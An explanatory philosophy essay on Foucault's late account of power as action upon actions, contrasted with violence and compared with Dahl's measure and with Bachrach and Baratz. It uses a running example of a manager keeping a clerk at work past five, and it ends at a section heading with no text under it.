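# Foucault on power: shaping what other people can do versus physical force

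## The question and the words it needs

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who wrote about madness, prisons and sexuality. His ideas about power spread into much of the humanities and social sciences. Late in his career he described power as action upon the actions of other people who could have acted otherwise. He distinguished it from violence, which acts on bodies, and denied that it is a thing anyone owns. People often use the word differently, as when they say that a kidnapper has a bound hostage in his power or that a party holds power until the next election.

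A small case makes the disagreements easier to see. A clerk wants to leave work at five. Her manager wants her there until seven, and he might go about it in any of these ways:

1. He picks her up and carries her back to her desk.
2. He locks the office door with her inside.
3. He threatens to dismiss her if she goes.
4. He docks her pay when she leaves early.
5. He puts her on a roster whose default finish is seven. She can have it changed, but she has to ask.
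6. He tells her that good colleagues stay.

Suppose each method usually works, so at half past six she is still in the office. In which versions has the manager exercised power?

Someone who thinks of power as getting one's way will count all six cases as power. Someone who thinks of it as coercion will include the carrying, the lock and the threat, and probably the docked pay, but will hesitate over the roster, since somebody has to set a finishing time. Another respectable view is that the carrying shows a lack of power, because a manager whose staff did as he wished would not need to lift them. Each of these answers is sensible, but they contradict one another.

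Social scientists have split in much the same way. The sociologist Robert Bierstedt called force "manifest power", which would make the locked door the plainest case of power. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) quote him in *Decisions and Nondecisions* but disagree. They argue that a power relation requires a conflict over what to do, in which the weaker party gives in because she fears losing something she values more than what she would gain by refusing. A robber who gets the wallet by saying "your money or your life" has exercised power, but if he has to kill his victim to get it, he has used force, and the victim has made no choice.

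On this scheme, the carrying and the lock are force. The threat of dismissal is power if the clerk understands it, believes it, and would mind losing her job more than losing her evening. If she stays to avoid having her pay docked, the manager has exercised power. If she leaves and takes the loss, he has resorted to the penalty itself, which Bachrach and Baratz treat as force and as an admission of defeat. They call the remark about good colleagues influence if she stays because she wants people she respects to think well of her, and authority if she finds the demand reasonable by her own values.

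The roster fits their categories worst. They class manipulation as a kind of force because a manipulated person does not choose, and often does not notice that anyone is demanding anything of her. A clerk who never thinks to question the seven o'clock finish looks like an example, but it is odd to put her in the same category as the clerk carried over the manager's shoulder. The roster also hardly hides the demand, since it is pinned to the wall for everyone to read. Their account of the category is inconsistent too, because manipulation involves a conflict of values in their text but not in their summary table.

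### Power to and power over

Some of the confusion comes from the word "power", which covers two ideas. *Power to* is an agent's ability to bring something about, whether or not other people are involved. The clerk has the power to type and to walk home. *Power over* is a relation in which one party affects what another does or can do. The manager has the power to lift sixty kilos, and the question of power over arises when he uses it on the clerk rather than on a filing cabinet.

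The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) classes Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt as theorists of power to. Hobbes defined a person's power as present means to some future good, and Arendt defined power as the human ability to act in concert. Max Weber defined power as power over, the probability that someone can carry out his will in a social relationship despite resistance. Philosophers still argue about how the two ideas fit together. Some treat power over as a kind of power to, since imposing one's will on people is itself an ability. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg thought the concepts too different to combine in one account.

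Foucault writes about power over people. He reserves the word "power" for relations between individuals or groups, and calls the ability to use, change or destroy things "capacity". A crane's strength is a capacity in this sense, so it is not a counterexample to his claims about power.

### Dahl's definition

Discussions of "power over" usually start from the definition that Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, gave in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Dahl reached this definition by comparing two men. One stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right, which they were already doing. The other is a policeman who orders traffic to turn at a junction where most cars go straight ahead, and the cars turn. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only his order changes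 what they do.

Dahl then put a number on the difference. Take the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and subtract the probability that B does it when A does not act:

M = P(B does x, given that A acts) − P(B does x, given that A does not act)

Dahl's example was a student called Jones who might read a long book over the holidays. Without any prompting, Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading it. If Dahl politely asks him to, the chance is still one in a hundred, so M is zero and the request carries no power. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred and M is 0.98. M can also be negative. Dahl imagined a son who would otherwise have stayed at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn.

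He thought a full description of someone's power needed more than a single number. It would also state the power's base, the means of using that base, and its scope, which is the range of things B does in response. The manager's base, for example, is the right to dismiss B, his means is the threat of dismissal, and his scope may be limited to what B does during office hours.

If the clerk stays late on one evening in ten when the manager does nothing, and on nine in ten when he threatens her, M is 0.8. M is the same if the remark about good colleagues or the roster works equally well. Even carrying her gives a high M if "is at her desk at six" counts as something she does, though sitting where somebody has put you is barely an action. The formula thus gives one quantity where Bachrach and Baratz distinguish force, influence and manipulation. Dahl knew this and deliberately used "power", "influence"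 and "control" interchangeably in the article, though he granted that many other purposes require separating them.

Dahl is not clear about whether A must intend the result. The political scientist David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, defends Dahl's definition against the complaint that it includes accidental effects, arguing that to "get" someone to do something implies purpose in ordinary English. That is a fair reading of the word, but Dahl also states that M is independent of A's intent, so the definition and the formula seem to conflict. In the roster example, the manager may have chosen seven o'clock to keep the clerk late, or he may have copied last year's template without thinking. Her evening and M are the same either way, and people will disagree about whether anyone exercised power over her.

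What Dahl's measure leaves out, by design, is how the change comes about. Foucault's account is mostly about that.

### Foucault and "The Subject and Power"

Foucault made his name in the 1960s with histories of madness, medicine and the human sciences. In 1969 the Collège de France in Paris elected him to a chair, which he named the History of Systems of Thought. Politics became more prominent in his work soon after. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault*, he was the main organiser of a group that sent surveys to French prisoners and collated their answers, so that prisoners could describe their conditions themselves. He also researched the history of the prison, which led to *Discipline and Punish* (1975). The book traced how armies, schools, factories and prisons came to train people's movements in detail and watch them individually.

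Foucault's most direct statement about power itself is a late essay, *The Subject and Power* (Foucault, 1982). He wrote it as an afterword to Hubert Dreyfus and Paul Rabinow's book about him, *Michel Foucault: Beyond Structuralism and Hermeneutics*, and the journal *Critical Inquiry* printed it in its summer issue the same year. Foucault wrote the first half, "Why Study Power?", in English, and Leslie Sawyer translated the second, "How Is Power Exercised?", from French. Nearly all the sentences that philosophers quote as his definition of power come from the translated half. One of them depends on a French pun that needed a translator's footnote, so it is unwise to rely too heavily on any single English word.

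Foucault opens the essay by saying that its ideas are neither a theory nor a methodology. He says his real theme for twenty years had been how human beings become subjects, a word he uses both for being under someone's control and for being tied to one's own identity. He needed a working notion of power for that research and found two. One came from law and concerned what makes power legitimate, and the other came from the study of institutions and concerned what the state is. Neither was much help in studying power between a psychiatrist and a patient, or a parent and a child. He therefore proposed to ask by what means people exercise power before asking what power is.

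Despite the disclaimer, it seems fair to test Foucault's statements as a philosopher would test a definition. He also wrote that such concepts need "constant checking", and he makes general claims about what power is, what it is not, and when it is absent.

### From war to government

For most of the 1970s, before the 1982 essay, Foucault described power as a kind of war. *Waging War, Waging Peace* (Kender, 2025) follows this idea through his lectures at the Collège de France. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz had called war a continuation of politics by other means. In 1973 Foucault reversed the saying, calling politics the continuation of civil war. *Discipline and Punish* took "perpetual battle" as its model for power, where older theories had used the contract. In the 1976 lectures, *Society Must Be Defended*, he presented the reversed saying as a general hypothesis and credited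 it to Nietzsche. He then spent much of the course on the history of the idea, as though he had begun to distance himself from it.

From 1978 Foucault's main term was "government". Until well into the eighteenth century, European writers discussed the government of children, souls and households as well as states. Foucault revived this broad usage to cover any more or less calculated direction of other people's conduct. By 1982 he was describing power's distinctive mode of action as "neither warlike nor juridical".

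Lemke (2010), in *Foucault's Hypothesis*, gives two reasons for the change. First, Foucault had wanted to get away from theories built on law and consent, but replacing law and consent with war and conquest only inverted those theories and left him unable to explain how people come to accept an arrangement. Second, the war model kept him focused on particular institutions, such as the prison and the hospital, with little to say about the state. The clerk's case illustrates the first reason. The war model fits the threat of dismissal quite well but explains much less about the remark about good colleagues, at least once she has started to believe it and repeat it to new staff.

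Scholars disagree about how completely Foucault broke with the war model. Kender argues from a manuscript, not yet published in full, that after 1976 Foucault still treated *politics* as a form of warfare, even while he identified *power* with government. He now had in mind the jurist Carl Schmitt's distinction between friend and enemy. If so, Foucault narrowed the war model rather than abandoning it. The essay itself keeps a trace of the model when it describes a lasting contest between power and freedom. His definition of power did change, though, because government in his sense requires that people have a choice, and a clash of forces does not.

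### The claims to be examined

Foucault's later account of power rests on four claims. The broadest is that power acts on actions, meaning what people do or might do. A roster or a remark may therefore count as an exercise of power, just as a threat may. This claim may be too broad, since almost everything in social life may affect what somebody else might do.

Foucault also held that power differs from violence, so the carrying would not count as power. This agrees with Bachrach and Baratz and contradicts Bierstedt. The locked door is harder to classify because nobody touches the clerk, yet she can no longer leave.

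Foucault also said that power needs free subjects. By "free" he meant only that several ways of behaving are open to a person, so a clerk under threat of dismissal is still free. The claim is still strange, because people usually think of power as taking away freedom.

The remaining claim is that nobody possesses power, and that it exists only when someone puts it into action. Foucault held this view before he turned to the study of government. Bachrach and Baratz had also denied that anyone can possess power, because a gun or the right to fire someone achieves nothing against a person who does not mind the consequences. Dahl's definition, however, begins with the words "A has power over B", and most people would say that the manager has power over the clerk even on a day when he has asked nothing of her.

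## How power acts on what people may do

In the second half of *The Subject and Power*, Foucault defines an exercise of power as "an action upon an action". It acts on what people do rather than "directly and immediately on others". For example, a manager who docks a clerk's pay for leaving at five does nothing to her body. She loses money if she leaves, but she still decides whether to go.

The definition requires two parties who both act. The manager announces a deduction, and the clerk stays or leaves. Her action need not exist yet when he acts, because Foucault includes actions that "may arise in the present or the future". A rule the manager issues in January can affect an evening in March that the clerk has not begun to plan. The rule alters her possible field of action, a phrase Foucault never spells out. The field must cover more than a list of things she could do, since after January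 she can still leave at five, but with a deduction. It must also include what she would gain or lose by each option, and the information and expectations attached to it.

Foucault writes of the exercise of power that "it incites, it induces, it seduces, it makes easier or more difficult". At the extreme, he adds, it constrains or forbids absolutely, which brings it close to physical force. People who think of power as a restraint tend to overlook that it can also make actions easier. Suppose a firm offers a free taxi home to any clerk who stays until seven. A clerk who gets this offer has lost nothing and gained an option, yet the firm has acted on her choice of how to spend the evening, just as it would by deducting pay if she left earlier. Lemke calls this the productive dimension of power relations. In Foucault's view, they enable people to do and experience things as well as holding them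 back.

Foucault also distinguishes power from consent. He accepts that consent or violence may be a condition or a result of a power relation, but he denies that power consists of either. The clerk's contract explains why she is in the office, and without it the manager would have no say over her evenings. But it does not explain how the manager gets her to stay until seven on a particular Tuesday.

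The clerk may accept the deduction and go home anyway. On Dahl's measure, the manager has no power over her in this matter if the deduction leaves the probability of her staying unchanged. Foucault's wording is less clear. He calls power a way in which some actions "modify" others, which suggests that her action has to change. But he also says that a power relation must leave open a whole range of responses, including unexpected ones, and refusal is presumably one of them. The most sensible reading is that the manager exercised power, because he changed the terms of her choice, but failed to get what he wanted.

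### Conduct and government

A translator's footnote explains Foucault's pun on the word "conduct". In French, *conduire* means to lead or drive, *se conduire* means to behave, and *la conduite* is behaviour. The English word has similar meanings: a guide conducts visitors round a castle, and the visitors' conduct may be good or bad. Foucault wanted both meanings together because, for him, to exercise power is to lead people who are also conducting themselves.

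In the English text, Foucault says that exercising power means guiding how people may behave and "putting in order the possible outcome". The French for the quoted phrase, *aménager la probabilité*, is plainer and means arranging probability. Making some actions more likely than others is close to what Dahl measured.

Foucault's general name for this activity is government, in the old, broad sense of the word. To govern is "to structure the possible field of action of others". His longest historical example in the essay is the Christian pastor, whose power he calls pastoral. A king could demand that his subjects die to save his throne, whereas a pastor had to be ready to sacrifice himself for his flock. The pastor looked after each person individually and for life, which required knowing what went on in their minds. From about the eighteenth century, Foucault argues, this way of directing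 people spread well beyond the churches. Its aim changed from salvation in the next world to health, security and a decent standard of living in this one. Those who practised it came to include doctors, teachers, welfare societies and employers.

A clerk's annual appraisal fits Foucault's description of power as action upon other people's actions quite well. Her manager asks about her ambitions and worries, writes down the answers and agrees some goals with her. Foucault would call this government even if the manager sincerely wants her to do well, because it is still an action upon her actions.

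### Capacity, communication and power

Foucault distinguishes power from objective capacity, such as a crane's strength, and from communication. Communication is harder to separate from power because most exercises of power involve telling somebody something. Foucault grants that communicating is always a way of acting upon other people, but he distinguishes conveying meaning from its results "in the realm of power," which the speaker may or may not intend. The clerk, for example, could understand the manager's remark about good colleagues perfectly and still leave at five.

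Capacities, communication and power are three kinds of relationship that always overlap in practice. Foucault illustrates this with a school. The building divides up the space, regulations govern the day, and everyone has a function. Pupils develop capacities by acquiring skills. They do so through communication, which includes lessons, questions and answers, orders, and signs that show each pupil's level. The school also exercises power over pupils by enclosing them, watching them, rewarding and punishing them, and ranking them in a hierarchy. Foucault calls such an arrangement, in which people have deliberately fitted the three together, a "block".

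The distinction between communication, power and capacity separates aspects of what goes on, and a single event in a school can have all three. A mark of six out of ten communicates how well a pupil did. It is also an exercise of power, because it rewards or punishes her and places her below the girl who got eight. If it makes her practise long division, the result is a capacity.

Foucault calls these blocks "disciplines", stretching the word a little, and says the balance within them varies. Monasteries and penitentiaries give most weight to obedience, workshops and hospitals to getting a task done, and apprenticeships to communication. Armies may give heavy weight to all three. When he says that European societies became disciplined from the eighteenth century onwards, he means that institutions looked for increasingly efficient ways of adjusting work, communication and power to one another,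 not that people grew more obedient.

An office is also a block of this sort. The clerk's skill with the accounts software, the emails telling her what is due and the roster on the wall all help to get the invoices out, so it is hard to say that any one arrangement exists only to control her. A late shift, for example, may exist because customers ring at half past six.

### Five headings for a power relation

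Foucault thinks it is legitimate but risky to study an office by starting from the firm and its rules. Much of what an institution does serves to keep it going, and someone who starts from its regulations will tend to see only law and coercion. He prefers to start from the relations between people and ask how the institution fixes those relations in place. He gives five headings for this analysis, which apply to the clerk's employer as follows.

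1. *Differentiations* are the differences in law, status, wealth or know-how that allow one person to act on another's actions. The manager can set the clerk's hours and she cannot set his. The firm can manage without her for a month more easily than she can manage without her wages. Foucault says that such differences are results of power relations as well as conditions, and the docked pay shows how: every deduction leaves her with less saved and a little less able to risk her job.
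2. *Objectives* are what the people who act on others are after, such as profit, keeping their privileges or carrying out an office. The firm may want someone to answer the phone until seven. The manager may want his own boss to see a full room.
3. *Means* include threats, words, economic inequality, surveillance with or without records, and rules that may or may not be explicit. The manager has used a deduction, a remark and a roster, and he may also have a log of when each door card leaves the building.
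4. *Forms of institutionalisation* range from custom to law to a closed apparatus with its own regulations. The clerk has a contract, a personnel department and perhaps an unwritten understanding that nobody leaves before the manager does. The state is present as well, if employment law limits what he may deduct. Foucault thought that power relations of all kinds had come increasingly under state control, although they did not originate in the state.
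5. *Degrees of rationalisation* concern how carefully somebody has fitted the means to the results and the cost. A frown at five o'clock is cheap and unreliable. Software that deducts pay by the minute is more certain, but it costs money, and it may provoke the whole office into complaining. Foucault counts the resistance people put up as one of the costs.

Foucault's list overlaps with Dahl's, which also covers the base of someone's power and the means of using it. Foucault's is better on institutions and resistance, but it has no heading for what Dahl called scope, the range of things the other person does in response. All five headings concern the party who acts and the setting he acts in. This is a real gap because Foucault defines power by its effect on other people's possible actions. It would help to add a sixth heading for which of the other person's options have changed and by how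 much.

### Changing the surroundings instead of the person

Foucault had worked out his fullest example of indirect control three years before the essay, in his 1979 lectures at the Collège de France, published in English as *The Birth of Biopolitics* (Foucault, 2008). On 21 and 28 March that year, he discussed American economists who explained all sorts of behaviour, including marriage and child-rearing, as responses to costs and benefits. Foucault considered Gary Becker of the University of Chicago the most radical of them, and he examined crime more closely than any other behaviour.

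Becker asked what a person gains from crime, whereas criminologists of the late nineteenth century had asked what kind of person becomes a criminal. In Foucault's summary, a crime is any action that puts a person at risk of a penalty, and a criminal is anyone who invests in such an action, hopes for a profit and accepts the risk of a loss. The book's editor notes that this definition of crime comes from a French survey article, not from Becker's paper. The general idea is Becker's, however. In *Foucault, Gary Becker and the Critique of Neoliberalism*, Newheiser quotes his rule that a person offends if he expects more utility from the offence than from spending his time and resources on something else.

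A crude example in money shows what follows. A thief can take goods worth £100, with a one in ten chance of a £500 fine. If he keeps the goods either way, his expected return is

100 − (0.1 × 500) = £50

If the police double the chance of catching a thief, his expected return from stealing can fall to zero. He then has less reason to steal, even though nobody has changed his character or found out who he is.

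How far this works depends on how readily people respond. Foucault imagines a big shop that loses a fifth of its turnover to theft, a figure he admits is arbitrary. Halving the loss takes little effort, but getting it below five per cent is very difficult. Similarly, easier divorce would prevent some crimes of passion but leave a core of others untouched. Enforcement also costs money, so past a certain point it is cheaper to tolerate the remaining offences. Becker therefore asked how many offences a society should permit. Eighteenth-century reformers such as Jeremy Bentham had also used calculations of cost and benefit, but Foucault thinks they dreamed of eliminating crime.

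Foucault's most detailed case is the drug market. By his account, until about 1970 the authorities tried to reduce supply by breaking up refining and distribution networks. The price rose, the big traffickers gained a stronger hold on the market, and addicts, who will pay almost anything, committed more crimes to find the money. In 1973 two economists, Eatherly and Moore, proposed treating buyers differently according to how they respond to price. New users would face the highest possible price, because they can still be put off, while addicts would get the drug cheaply so that they had no need to rob anybody. The policy changes the price each group faces, without giving either group treatment or moral instruction.

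Foucault concludes that this way of thinking points towards a society in which government acts "on the rules of the game rather than on the players". In his manuscript for the lecture, he adds that the framework around the individual should be loose enough to let him play. He also says that treating someone as an economic agent means that power can act on him only through the part of his behaviour that responds to gains and losses, not that all his behaviour is economic.

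In his lecture of 28 March, published in *The Birth of Biopolitics*, Foucault discussed the kind of person this sort of government requires. Becker had suggested that economics could study any conduct that responds systematically to changes in its environment, even if the conduct is not rational in the usual sense. Foucault called this a "colossal definition" and noted that most economists did not accept it. He was interested in how it reversed the eighteenth-century view, in which government had to leave economic man alone because he served the general interest best by pursuing his own. Becker's economic man responds predictably when somebody alters his surroundings, which makes him "eminently governable".

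Becker argued that this works even on people who don't calculate carefully. Newheiser explains the argument with the example of people who spend absurd amounts on twee figurines. If food prices rise, they will buy fewer figurines because they have less money left, whether or not they calculate anything. A change in what people can afford pushes impulsive and prudent people in roughly the same direction, and across a large population the result is predictable even when individuals are not. A government or an employer can therefore steer people without knowing much about any of them.

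*Discipline and Punish* describes discipline as starting with a model of correct behaviour, then watching, drilling and correcting each person until they match it. A disciplinary manager would have the clerk sign in and out and comment on her timekeeping until staying late became a habit. A manager of the type Foucault describes in 1979 instead sets the deduction and the default, and takes no interest in whether she is diligent. He needs only enough clerks to stay to cover the phones.

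The contrast is useful but less sharp than Foucault's phrase about rules and players suggests. Foucault says that Becker's definition would allow economics to include the behavioural techniques of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which use reinforcement to produce regular responses to stimuli. His example of their use is a psychiatric hospital, a highly disciplinary institution. Reinforcement also changes people. After two years of deductions, the clerk may stay until seven without thinking about the money, and by then the manager has trained her, whether or not he meant to.

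Scholars disagree about whether Foucault approved of what he was describing. Behrent (2009), in *Liberalism without Humanism*, argues that Foucault strategically endorsed neoliberalism in these years. Newheiser reads the lectures as a careful criticism of it. Economists such as Becker claimed to protect individual liberty, and Newheiser takes Foucault to reply that people's free choices are the means of governing them. Becker, who read the lectures late in life, said he found it hard to see anything in them that Foucault disliked about Becker's work. There is evidence for both views, since Foucault remarks both on the tolerance such a society would show to minorities and on how manageable its members would be. Whether or not he approved, he plainly regarded altering people's surroundings as a way of governing them.

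### The docked pay, the roster and the remark

Docking a clerk's pay if she leaves is an exercise of power. She can still stay or leave, but leaving now loses her money. Bachrach and Baratz would have to reclassify the deduction as force once she walks out, but Foucault would not. His account also explains why deductions work better on some clerks than on others. A clerk who has to collect a child at half past five will accept almost any deduction to leave, just as an addict will buy at almost any price, so a larger deduction will only make her poorer.

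The roster is also a mild exercise of power. The clerk can have the seven o'clock finish changed, but she has to ask, which takes some effort and draws attention to her. She also learns from the roster what the firm regards as normal. Behavioural economists would call a default like this a nudge. It fits Bachrach and Baratz's categories badly, but Foucault's words about making things more difficult describe it well.

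The case is less certain if the manager copied the hours from last year's template without thinking. Foucault describes government as action that is "more or less considered or calculated", and "less" could include action that involves very little thought, but his second heading requires that somebody have an objective. The copied roster still structures the clerk's evening, though it seems fair to say that nobody is yet *governing* her by it. That changes once she asks for an earlier finish and the manager sees how convenient the present hours are and refuses.

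The manager's remark that good colleagues stay is communication, and it is also power if it changes what leaving means to the clerk. Going home at five now means letting people down. This fits the other half of Foucault's interest in how people become subjects, because the remark attaches her to an identity and relies on her to act on it. Unlike the deduction, it works by changing the clerk herself. A colleague who overheard the remark but did not care what the manager thought of her would be unaffected, whereas a deduction would apply to her too.

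### Whether every influence is power

Foucault's definition of power as action that modifies other people's actions covers much more than a manager setting a clerk's roster. When a stranger takes the last seat on the clerk's bus, she stands. When a colleague mentions that the five o'clock train is not running, she stays at her desk until the next one. Foucault even says that communication produces effects of power by "modifying the field of information between partners", which seems to include the news about the train. If all of this is power, we can no longer use the word to identify what is special about the manager.

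Foucault partly accepts the charge. He writes that a society without power relations "can only be an abstraction", because living together means being able to act on one another's actions. He calls this possibility "coextensive with every social relationship", but a possibility need not be acted on. The colleague could steer the clerk by what she tells her about trains, but she is not necessarily doing so whenever she reports a cancellation. Foucault also does not think that any particular power relation is necessary just because some power relations must exist.

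Foucault speaks of mechanisms of power only where certain people exercise it over others, so a snowstorm that keeps the clerk in the office exercises no power over her. A rise in rents that nobody planned is probably excluded for the same reason, even if it makes her more afraid of losing her job. Foucault also excludes cases in which she has no possible response left, but his definition still covers the cases of the bus and the train.

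Foucault's word "government" could support a narrower definition of power that counts only attempts to direct what somebody does. This would exclude the stranger on the bus, and also the colleague, unless she invented the cancellation to get help with the filing. The narrower definition fits much of what Foucault says, and it would bring him close to Baldwin's reading of Dahl, in which getting someone to do something implies a purpose. But it also excludes cases he cared about. He proposed to start from a set of struggles that included opposition to the power of men over women. Men who talk over women in meetings often have no plan to silence them, but the women still speak less as a result.

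It seems better to keep the wide definition and use the five headings to sort the cases. Almost nothing about the stranger on the bus fits under them. He has no standing advantage over the clerk and no aim concerning her, and nobody has organised or calculated anything beyond the ordinary custom of first come, first served. The meeting involves differences in status, an established custom and a familiar means, and only the objective is in doubt. All five headings apply to the manager. Power can then be more or less organised, and the stranger's share of it is too slight to matter. Foucault does not put it this way, although his fifth heading already concerns degrees. This approach leaves no sharp line between power and mere influence, which may frustrate anyone who wanted a definition that would draw one.

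The philosopher Amy Allen has argued that Foucault's idea of social life is narrow and impoverished because he treats all interaction as strategic. If she is right, he cannot account for two friends who talk something over simply to understand it, because on his view each must be trying to get something out of the other.

The philosopher Paul Patton replies that Foucault explicitly acknowledged forms of interaction that are not strategic, and in some cases endorsed them. Patton's main argument is that Foucault's strategic concept of power dates from the years when he modelled power on war, and that his later idea of power as government does not commit him to treating all interaction as strategic.

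*The Subject and Power* mostly supports Patton. Foucault distinguishes three uses of the word "strategy": choosing means to an end, trying to gain an advantage by anticipating what others will do, and depriving an opponent of the means to fight. He says the three come together in war and games, which he calls a very special type of situation. A teacher who shows a pupil how to do long division chooses a means to an end and acts on what the pupil will do next, but she isn't trying to outwit him. Allen could still cite Foucault's claim, in the same pages, that every power relationship contains at least a potential struggle. But that claim is about power relationships, and the friends' conversation isn't necessarily one just because either of them could turn it into one.

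Patton also concedes that the idea of action upon action does not settle which ways of governing other people are acceptable. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking structures the patient's field of possible action, and the manager who docks the clerk's pay structures hers. Calling both of these exercises of power does not criticize either, though many readers hear it as criticism. Foucault described the questioning of power relations as a permanent political task. Someone who does this on the clerk's behalf can use Foucault's headings to describe how the manager keeps her until seven, but will need some other standard to show that he ought to let her go home.

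## Where physical force ends and power begins

The docked pay, the roster and the remark all leave the clerk to decide when she goes home. If the manager picks her up and carries her back to her desk, her decision makes no difference to where she ends up. Foucault calls this violence. A relationship of violence, he writes, acts "upon a body or upon things" and "closes the door on all possibilities". The person subjected to it can only be passive. If she resists, the violent party can only try to reduce her resistance.

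In Foucault's account, a manager exercises power over a clerk only if the clerk remains "to the very end" a person who acts, with several responses open to her. If the manager threatens to dismiss her, she may bargain or look for another job, and the manager has to take those possibilities into account. Carrying her is physical force, because the manager then has to deal only with her weight and how hard she struggles.

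Foucault's wording combines two tests that usually agree. One is what the manager acts on, and the other is what he leaves the clerk able to do. By both tests, carrying her is violence and the threat is power. But suppose he lets down the tyres of her bicycle. He has acted on a thing, which suggests violence, yet she can still walk home or catch a bus, and he has made leaving harder much as a deduction does. The second test fits the rest of Foucault's account better, since he defines power by its effects on possible actions. Acting on things can't be enough for violence, because chopping firewood is only an exercise of objective capacity. Carrying the clerk is violence because she could have chosen where to go and the manager moves her as he would move an object.

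### The threat and the locked door

The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz (1925–2002) analyzed threats in a passage that Pearl (2018) quotes at length in *Popitz's Imaginative Variation on Power as Model for Critical Phenomenology*. In a threat, one person lets another know that she will suffer some harm if she does not do what he wants, and will avoid it if she does. A threat therefore attaches a penalty to one of two choices and presupposes that she could make either. This makes the threat of dismissal a case of power rather than physical force for Foucault, as it was for Bachrach and Baratz.

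The same goes for threats of violence. If the manager threatened to break the clerk's arm, he would be committing a crime, but until he did it he would still be trying to influence her decision. Foucault allows for this when he writes that power can "shelter itself behind whatever threats it can imagine". His distinction does not measure how bad the clerk's options are, so in his sense she still has a choice. People who say she has none usually mean, rightly, that nobody should have to make such a choice.

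The locked door is a harder case, even though Foucault's phrase about closing the door seems to fit it. The manager has touched the lock, not the clerk. She can't leave, but she can still shout, ring the police, try the window, get on with the invoices or sit with her arms folded, so he has closed off only one possibility. Foucault also says that power "in the extreme" forbids absolutely, and a lock is about as absolute as a prohibition in an office is likely to be. On the other hand, she will be in the room at half past six whether she is desperate to go or happy to stay, so her choice plays no part in whether she leaves.

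The best way to resolve this is to consider one action at a time. The lock physically prevents the clerk from leaving, just as carrying her does. But she still chooses what to do in the room, and the manager can influence that only through threats, deductions or remarks. The lock is enough if he wants his own boss to see a full room. If he wants someone to answer the phone, he needs her to pick it up and be civil to the customer, and he can't make her do that by lifting her or locking her in.

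Foucault's claim that violence closes off "all possibilities" makes better sense if it means all the possibilities that matter to the result in question. This reading adds to what he wrote, but if violence had to close off literally every possibility, very little would qualify. Even a man being broken on the wheel, one of Foucault's own examples, could pray or curse.

Physical force can also turn into power over time. The manager carries the clerk for about a minute, and she can get up again once he puts her down. If she stays in her chair because she expects him to carry her back, his act of violence has become a threat, and she and the colleagues who watched are now responding to it.

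### Violence as an instrument

Foucault says that using power does not exclude using violence, any more than it excludes obtaining consent, though people who quote his contrast between power and violence often leave this out. He thinks power can "never do without one or the other" and often needs both at once. It may even "pile up the dead". But he denies that violence is power's "primitive form, its permanent secret, and its last resource", something revealed when polite instructions fail.

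The view Foucault rejects is quite plausible in an office. If the manager dismisses the clerk and she still comes in the next morning, a guard will ask her to leave. If she refuses, the police may well carry her out. The philosopher John Searle holds that political power consists of rights and duties that people collectively accept. But he adds, as Menge (2019) points out in *Violence and the materiality of power*, that people will keep accepting them only under a permanent threat of force from the police and the army.

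Foucault could accept all of this about the guard and the police. They are conditions of the manager's power, as the clerk's contract is, but they don't explain why the clerk stayed until seven when her colleague, with the same contract and the same guard downstairs, went home at five.

His claim that power always relies on violence or consent is less secure. He gives no argument for it, and the roster is hard to fit to it, since nobody forced the clerk to finish at seven or asked her to agree to it. One could count the contract she signed as consent, or the guard who would remove her if she lost her job as violence. But by following enough links of that kind, one could find consent or violence behind almost anything.

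### Bodies in the earlier work

Foucault had not always drawn the line here. In the opening lecture of his course *Psychiatric Power* (Foucault, 2007), given on 7 November 1973, he said that "all power is physical" because in the end it always applies to the body. In a 1975 interview quoted in *Towards an Analytic of Violence* (Maze, 2018), he said that nothing is "more material, physical, corporal than the exercise of power". At first sight, these remarks are hard to reconcile with an essay that assigns bodies to violence and actions to power.

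The lecture's own example makes the conflict look smaller. Foucault assembled an imaginary asylum from the writings of early psychiatrists. One of them, François Emmanuel Fodéré, proposed in 1817 to put asylums in remote forests or old castles, with staff in distinctive costumes and artificial thunder to amaze the patients. The imaginary asylum regulated time and movement continuously, and Foucault says its order "works on bodies". Fodéré also wanted the doctor to have a noble physique, lively eyes and a strong voice, because these would impress the mad. The doctor's body matters a great deal, but he need not touch anyone, because a patient who sees a large, confident man does as he is told. In Foucault's 1982 terms, the doctor uses his physique to act upon the patient's actions.

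In the same lecture Foucault criticised the word "violence", which he had used in his early history of madness. He thought it encouraged people to assume that nonviolent power was not physical. So by "physical" in 1973 he does not mean what he means by "violent" in 1982. Even the docked pay is physical in the 1973 sense, because it gets a person's body into a chair.

*Discipline and Punish* is harder to reconcile with the essay. Judith Butler, in *Bodies and power, revisited*, quotes a sentence from the book in which power relations have "an immediate hold" on the body and "train it, torture it, force it to carry out tasks". In 1982 Foucault wrote nearly the opposite, that power does not act "directly and immediately" on others. In the earlier sentence he lists torture among the things power relations do to the body, without suggesting that it belongs to a different kind of relationship.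 Butler nevertheless sees the body in that book as more than passive. Foucault thought a body became useful only if it was both productive and subjected, and he described prison revolts as revolts "at the level of the body". Butler concludes that power can change direction at the point where somebody applies it.

The book also describes drill, which Foucault explicitly called non-violent. The philosopher Axel Honneth disagreed. According to Menge, Honneth argued that a position of power can become stable only through shared norms, a practical compromise, or the permanent use of force. Pupils and prisoners have not agreed to anything, so Honneth concluded that Foucault's discipline must be a one-sided rule of force.

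Menge replies with the example of a child learning to write neatly. The teacher checks her grip, pressure and posture, and chooses the next exercise accordingly. Nobody hurts the child or moves her hand for her. Before long she is judging her own letters by the teacher's standard, though she never agreed to it. Nothing on Honneth's list covers this. The reply is convincing about handwriting but less so about prisons, where inmates do their exercises behind locked doors and know what will happen if they stop.

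In 1975, Foucault counted torture and forced labour among the things power relations do, but by 1982 he classified them as violence that somebody may use in the service of power. He does not seem to have changed his mind about whether power involves bodies. The new classification fits his move from war to government as a model, because a general has little reason to distinguish between an enemy who surrenders a position and one who is killed.

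### Arendt's opposites

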